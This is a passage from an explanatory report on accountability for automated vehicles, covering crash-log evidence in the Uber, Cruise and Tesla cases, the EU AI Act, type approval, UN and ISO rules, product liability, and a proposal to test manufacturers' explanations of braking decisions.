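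The loss of privacy may be harder to accept than the cost of storage. A minute of video from six cameras shows everyone on the street, including people who had nothing to do with the braking. Encrypting the video, storing it only briefly, and allowing only investigators with a legal reason to open it would reduce the intrusion.

### Tempe: a log that showed the software changing its mind

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the automated driving system. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not punish anyone, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

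| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
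| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The sensors had detected her more than 100 metres away. But each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating a woman who was steadily crossing the road as a new object. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

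The software did not detect the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it did not brake then because Uber had programmed a one-second delay to prevent emergency braking after false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down. It hit her at about 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

An ordinary event data recorder could have shown the speed and the late braking, and the crash would have looked like a failure to detect a pedestrian in the dark. With the classification log, investigators could identify two design decisions that engineers could change. The log did not show why the network switched from "bicycle" to "other", but the NTSB didn't need to know that to find fault with the rest of the design.

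A camera inside the car and data about the operator's phone showed that she had been streaming a television programme and looking away from the road. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The log helped investigators assign blame to several parties, but only the operator faced a criminal penalty. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

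### San Francisco: data that the company had and did not fully disclose

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. According to an engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact.

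The taxi's cameras had recorded the dragging, and Cruise staff knew about it by the next morning. In its suspension order of 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the second movement. The department learned of it from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, sometimes over a bad internet connection, and had relied on the video to show the dragging without mentioning it themselves.

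Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. The first ones it sent to the US road safety regulator left out the dragging, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. In November 2024 it admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine. Losing its California permits cost it far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

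The video was clear and complete, so better recorders would have made no difference here. Cruise controlled the video and chose what to point out. It eventually faced consequences, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but only because one agency happened to tell another what it knew. Accountability would depend less on luck and on the company's candour if there were a duty to hand over the full recording within a fixed time.

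### Key Largo: data recovered from the car

The outcome of a 2025 trial in Miami depended partly on data that Tesla had said it could not find. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked car. The driver had dropped his phone and was looking for it.

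The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that an expert for the victims' side had recovered traces of the missing data from the car's computer. The traces showed that the car had sent a file about the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its local copy. Tesla later found the file on its servers and denied hiding it on purpose.

The victims' lawyers used the data to argue that the car had detected the obstacles ahead and failed to respond. Other data supported Tesla by showing that the driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Juries don't give reasons, so no one can know how much the recovered file mattered, but without it the victims would have had much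 less evidence of what the car had detected.

Getting the file took a court case and a skilled expert, and happened more than five years after the crash. A court's power to order disclosure helps little if nobody outside the company knows that a file exists. One inexpensive remedy would be a small, tamper-proof list, stored in the car, of every crash file the car creates, sends or deletes. An investigator could read this list through the same standard interface as the other recorders.

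## What European law requires and who is liable

If a crash like the one in Key Largo happened in the EU, three areas of European law would affect the case. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, type approval determines whether a vehicle may go on sale, and liability law determines who pays when a vehicle harms someone. The AI Act has so far had the least effect on cars, although it is the best known of the three.

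### How the AI Act reaches a car

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU laws cover and that needs an independent check before sale. Software that steers and brakes a car meets this definition.

However, Annex I of the Act divides these product laws into two groups. The high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as toys and lifts. Section B contains the main laws on vehicle approval, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, and almost none of the duties apply directly to products under these laws.

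The "Digital Omnibus on AI", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this arrangement. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks the changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the new Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. The rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials, apply only once vehicle law has incorporated the Act's requirements.

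Article 109 is the Act's main link to automated driving. It amends Regulation 2019/2144 so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components in automated vehicles. The table applies these requirements to the van scene.

| Article | Requirement | Possible meaning for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Plan for false and missing roadside reports |
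| 10 | Use suitable training and test data | Include correctly labelled vans with open doors |
| 11 and 12 | Document the system and log events | Record roadside messages and the car's response |
| 13 | Let professional users interpret the output | Show the taxi company why the car braked |
| 14 | Allow human oversight | Let a remote operator intervene |
| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | Cope with a dirty lens or a forged message |

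Article 109 has applied since 27 July 2026, but it binds the Commission, not carmakers, and sets no deadline. According to a recital in the Omnibus, the laws in Section B are expected to incorporate the requirements "in due course". So 2 August 2028, when high-risk duties start to apply to products in Annex I, is not a general deadline for carmakers.

The Omnibus treats machinery more strictly than vehicles. It moves machinery into Section B but obliges the Commission to adopt matching requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must also reflect the Act's articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, points out that the mandate for vehicles covers only the requirements for the system, not the duties of the companies that provide and use it. Type approval has its own rules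 on some of these matters, which narrows the gap, but the Commission has no deadline for closing it.

AITHENA's policy report is misleading on this point. Wijbenga and colleagues class many automotive applications as high-risk and write that these "must comply with rigorous requirements" on data quality, transparency and other matters. They then mention the route through vehicle law but call it a "direct legal link". A carmaker could easily conclude that Articles 9 to 15 apply to it directly. The original Act of 2024 already exempted vehicles in this way, so the Omnibus does not explain the mistake.

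The roadside unit may face stricter rules than the car. Annex III of the Act lists AI safety components for managing and operating road traffic as high-risk, and the exemption for vehicles doesn't cover them. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, published by ERTICO, a European association for intelligent transport, gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of what the duties will cover from 2 December 2027. If the unit's cyclist detector falls into this category, which seems likely, its maker will have to meet the requirements in the table directly, and the city that operates it will have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

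The software that explains the braking to the passenger could fall outside the high-risk category. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger someone. A wrong explanation on a driverless taxi's screen probably endangers nobody, but a wrong takeover message in a Level 3 car could kill someone. If the taxi has a talking assistant, the Act's transparency rules may require it to tell passengers that they are dealing with an AI, but this duty doesn't require its explanation of the braking to be true.

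Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the main reasons behind a decision that significantly affects them, if an organisation based it on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. But the article excludes the critical infrastructure group, which includes road traffic, so the passenger can't use it against the taxi company or the city.

The passenger would gain little even if the Commission copied Article 13 into vehicle law, because the article is for "deployers". The Act defines these as people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. This covers the taxi company but not the passenger, the cyclist or the driver behind.

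### Approving a driverless car

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve automated driving systems that need no driver. As adopted in 2022, it covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a defined area or on a fixed route between two hubs, as well as automated parking. A robotaxi like the one in the van scene would count as a vehicle carrying people in a defined area.

The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar human-driven transport. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety analysis, audits how it manages safety, checks whether its simulations are credible, and has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report safety problems.

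The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible safety target. Road tests alone could hardly prove that a car meets it. If deaths occur at random, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would need just over eight years, and a major software update could make much of that evidence outdated.

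The United Nations is introducing similar rules for a much larger group of countries. On 24 June 2026 its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved an international regulation for driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation relies on a safety case and a safety management system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. For the van scene, part of it might look like this:

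- Claim: the car responds safely to reports of road users whom its own sensors can't detect.
- Argument: false reports are rare, and the car brakes no harder than the situation requires.
- Evidence: error rates from roadside units, simulations with false reports, and track tests with a car following behind.

An auditor could then ask where the error rates came from, or what happens if the vehicle behind is a lorry instead of a car. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the safety management system must cover the product's whole life. The rules on testing and on monitoring after deployment resemble those in the EU regulation.

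The UN regulation is not yet legally in force, although headlines announced that the UN had "adopted" it. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation, provisionally number 185, will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. The World Forum also approved a companion Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement.

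None of the EU rules described here requires a manufacturer to explain why a learned model made a particular decision. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, comes fairly close, because it requires the manufacturer to explain the software's architecture in outline and show how it arrived at the system's logic. For an end-to-end network, the manufacturer could probably comply by describing the training data and procedure, without explaining why the car braked on a given street.

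Wijbenga and colleagues note that Regulation 157 doesn't mention AI. Regulation 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to identify which systems an update might affect, but not to analyse how it could change the behaviour of a learned model. Wijbenga and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by the UN working party on automated vehicles as a basis for adding explainability, transparency, data management and robustness to the test method. An authority examining a safety case might well ask for an explanation if the manufacturer's argument depends on one. It is not yet clear how often authorities will do so under the new UN regulation.

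The best-known European approval of an end-to-end system is the Dutch authority RDW's provisional approval of Tesla's FSD (Supervised). It appears to rest on Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, which allows authorities to approve new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. The manufacturer has to describe the risks and provide test results showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as the rules require. A provisional approval is valid only in the country that grants it, although other countries can accept it until the Commission decides.

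Article 39 therefore requires proof of safety but does not require the network to be interpretable. The decision is a weak precedent for a driverless car, however, because the authority could rely on a human driver to correct the system's mistakes.

### What the ISO standards add

Manufacturers often support their safety arguments with standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The table draws on the comparison by Wijbenga and colleagues and adds an example for each standard.

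| Standard | What it asks for that bears on AI | What it leaves out | Example in the van scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (functional safety) | Structured analysis of hazards from faults in electronics and software | Opaque models, unfamiliar data, systems that change | The computer that runs the detector fails |
| ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality) | Safe behaviour when nothing is broken, including in unexpected situations | Specific methods to show that a model copes with situations missing from its training data | The detector works as designed but takes the van's door for a barrier |
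| ISO/PAS 8800 (safety and AI) | Control of errors and inadequate outputs from AI elements, including the effects of AI outside the vehicle | Detailed guidance on methods such as deep neural networks, and on tools that use AI | A wrong label in the training data, or a mistake by the roadside detector |
| ISO/TS 5083 (automated driving systems) | Safe design, testing and monitoring of Level 3 and 4 systems, with safety properties for machine learning | Detailed guidance on model updates and on data that change over time | A new software version reacts differently to roadside reports |

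ISO/PAS 8800 is especially relevant to CCAM because a fault in a roadside unit's detector can affect a car that is working properly. Its lack of detail on deep neural networks is a serious limitation because most detectors use them. "PAS" and "TS" mark these two documents as specifications that ISO can publish before experts agree on a full standard.

The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a company that ignores them may have trouble persuading an authority that its development process was sound. Following all four would not show why the car braked, but the records they call for could help an engineer find out.

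### Who pays if the report was false

Suppose the roadside unit mistakes a poster for a cyclist and the car brakes hard. The driver behind runs into it and breaks her wrist. She could claim against the carmaker under the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A car that reached the market earlier stays under the 1985 directive, even if it crashes years later.

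The new Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It explicitly counts software as a product, so a company that supplies the carmaker with a defective detector can be liable too. The driver can claim for her wrist injury and for damage to her private car. The taxi company can't use the Directive to claim for its robotaxi, because only natural persons can claim and the Directive excludes damage to the defective product itself.

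She has to show that the car was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. False reports from roadside units are foreseeable, so it is hard for the carmaker to blame everything on the message. The carmaker could still argue that braking was the safest response to a report the car had no time to check.

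If the claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. This is the closest the law on vehicles comes to a right to an explanation, but it applies only in court and after the damage has occurred.

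The Directive then helps claimants with several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can try to rebut.

| What the court presumes | Condition | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The carmaker withholds its record of the roadside message |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The car lacks a test or safeguard that the law demands |
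| A defect | The damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use | The car makes an emergency stop on a clear, empty road with no warning from anyone |
| That the defect caused the damage | The defect is established, and the damage is typical of it | Someone runs into a car that brakes for no reason |
| A defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and what the claimant alleges is likely | Nobody can tell why an end-to-end network braked |

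The last presumption matters most for learned models. According to a recital, claimants shouldn't have to explain an AI system's inner workings to show that proof is too difficult. The manufacturer, rather than the victim, can therefore bear the consequences when a network can't be interpreted. The carmaker has a good chance of rebutting the presumption if it can show that a real cyclist was approaching and that braking prevented a collision, but it may have to pay if it can't explain the braking at all. This gives it a financial reason to invest in explanations that withstand testing, since the driver's lawyers can hire an expert to challenge one that is merely plausible.

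The presumption still requires the driver to show that a defect is likely. If the cyclist was real and the car braked sensibly, she wouldn't win just because the network is opaque. Her compensation could also fall if she was following too closely.

The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the company has, so a carmaker that never stored the roadside message cannot hand it over. Under a recital, a product without the logging equipment required by law can be presumed defective, but neither of the recorders required by UN Regulations 157 and 160 stores roadside messages. Where the law requires no record, a manufacturer might decide that keeping less data reduces its legal risk. The presumption for cases that are too difficult to prove works against this strategy, but it is not yet clear how readily courts will use it.

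The carmaker might also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence would be weak in the van scene, because engineers already know that detectors mistake one object for another and that roadside reports can be wrong.

The maker of the roadside unit can be liable if the unit was defective. How the Directive treats the messages is less clear. It covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, and a recital gives continuous traffic data for a navigation system as an example. But another recital states that information is not a product, and a warning about one cyclist could count as either a digital service or information. The Directive's rules on connected services also depend on whether the manufacturer controls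 or agrees to the connection, and a carmaker may have no agreement with this city. Ordinary internet access doesn't count as such a service, so a claim against a mobile network operator would probably need another legal basis.

If both the car and the roadside unit were defective, each manufacturer is liable to the driver for the full amount. She can recover all of it from either company and leave the two to divide the cost. This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, because she doesn't have to wait for investigators to work out how much each company contributed to the harm.

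### What national law still decides

The city operates the roadside unit but didn't make it, so the Product Liability Directive normally doesn't apply to the city. To claim that the city neglected the camera, the driver would have to rely on national law about fault or the liability of public bodies.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, might have helped her. Courts could have ordered companies and other users to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. The withdrawal has less effect on claims against carmakers, since the Product Liability Directive contains similar tools,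 than on claims against operators of roadside units, whose involvement distinguishes CCAM from ordinary automated driving.

National law also governs the liability of drivers and vehicle owners. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries it causes in operation, even if not at fault. Compulsory motor insurance usually pays the victim first, and the insurer may then try to recover the money from a manufacturer. Criminal liability is also a matter of national law.

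Each member state's traffic rules determine whether a car may drive without a driver. Wijbenga and colleagues warn that a driving function can be certified but illegal in some member states, or legal but uncertified. They recommend a European certification scheme and a clear framework for liability and insurance. Certification alone wouldn't determine who is liable, because an approved car can still be defective.

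### Should the law require explanations?

Wijbenga and colleagues want authorities to set minimum explainability requirements for safety-critical models, such as visual evidence for a predictive model's decisions. Manufacturers would have to provide local and global explanations and uncertainty estimates for perception, prediction and planning, as well as a model card with every model they deploy.

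This example fails in the van scene, where the camera images did not show the reason for the braking. A requirement for a saliency map would also be easy to meet with a map that looks convincing but is wrong. AITHENA's indicator for explainable layers had the same weakness.

The alternative is to regulate how the vehicle behaves and leave the technical means to the manufacturer. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* describes the UN safety standards as "outcome-focused". Under this approach, an end-to-end network and a planner with written rules must meet the same standard, and a manufacturer doesn't have to choose a system that drives worse because its decisions are easier to explain. The law also doesn't become outdated when better explanation methods replace saliency maps.

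But tests of behaviour can miss a car that does the right thing for the wrong reason. A network that brakes because of a reflection on a facade may pass every test on streets without such reflections. Authorities can't just wait for rare failures to appear on the road, because verifying a very low death rate takes 30 million hours. The motoring federation FIA's statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* also cautions against treating the UN rules as "the definitive validation" of the technology.

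The better course seems to be to test explanations by their results too. For a sample of recorded events, an authority could ask the manufacturer to

1. reproduce the car's decision with the original data and software
2. name the input that it believes caused the decision
3. remove or change that input and run the software again
4. show that the decision changes as predicted, while comparable changes to other inputs have less effect.

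In the van scene, the manufacturer would test the explanation "Braking for cyclist" by removing the roadside message. If the car still brakes, the explanation was probably wrong, although the car may have had a second sufficient reason to brake. The test does not need a readable object list, so an end-to-end network could pass it. Manufacturers would have to keep the received messages, enough sensor data and the exact software version, which would somewhat reduce the privacy of people on the street.

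The Commission could introduce such a rule when it next revises the detailed rules for automated vehicles, because it must then take the AI Act's requirements on logging and transparency into account. It could start with collisions and emergency braking, where a wrong explanation does the most damage, and let manufacturers decide what, if anything, to show passengers during ordinary driving.
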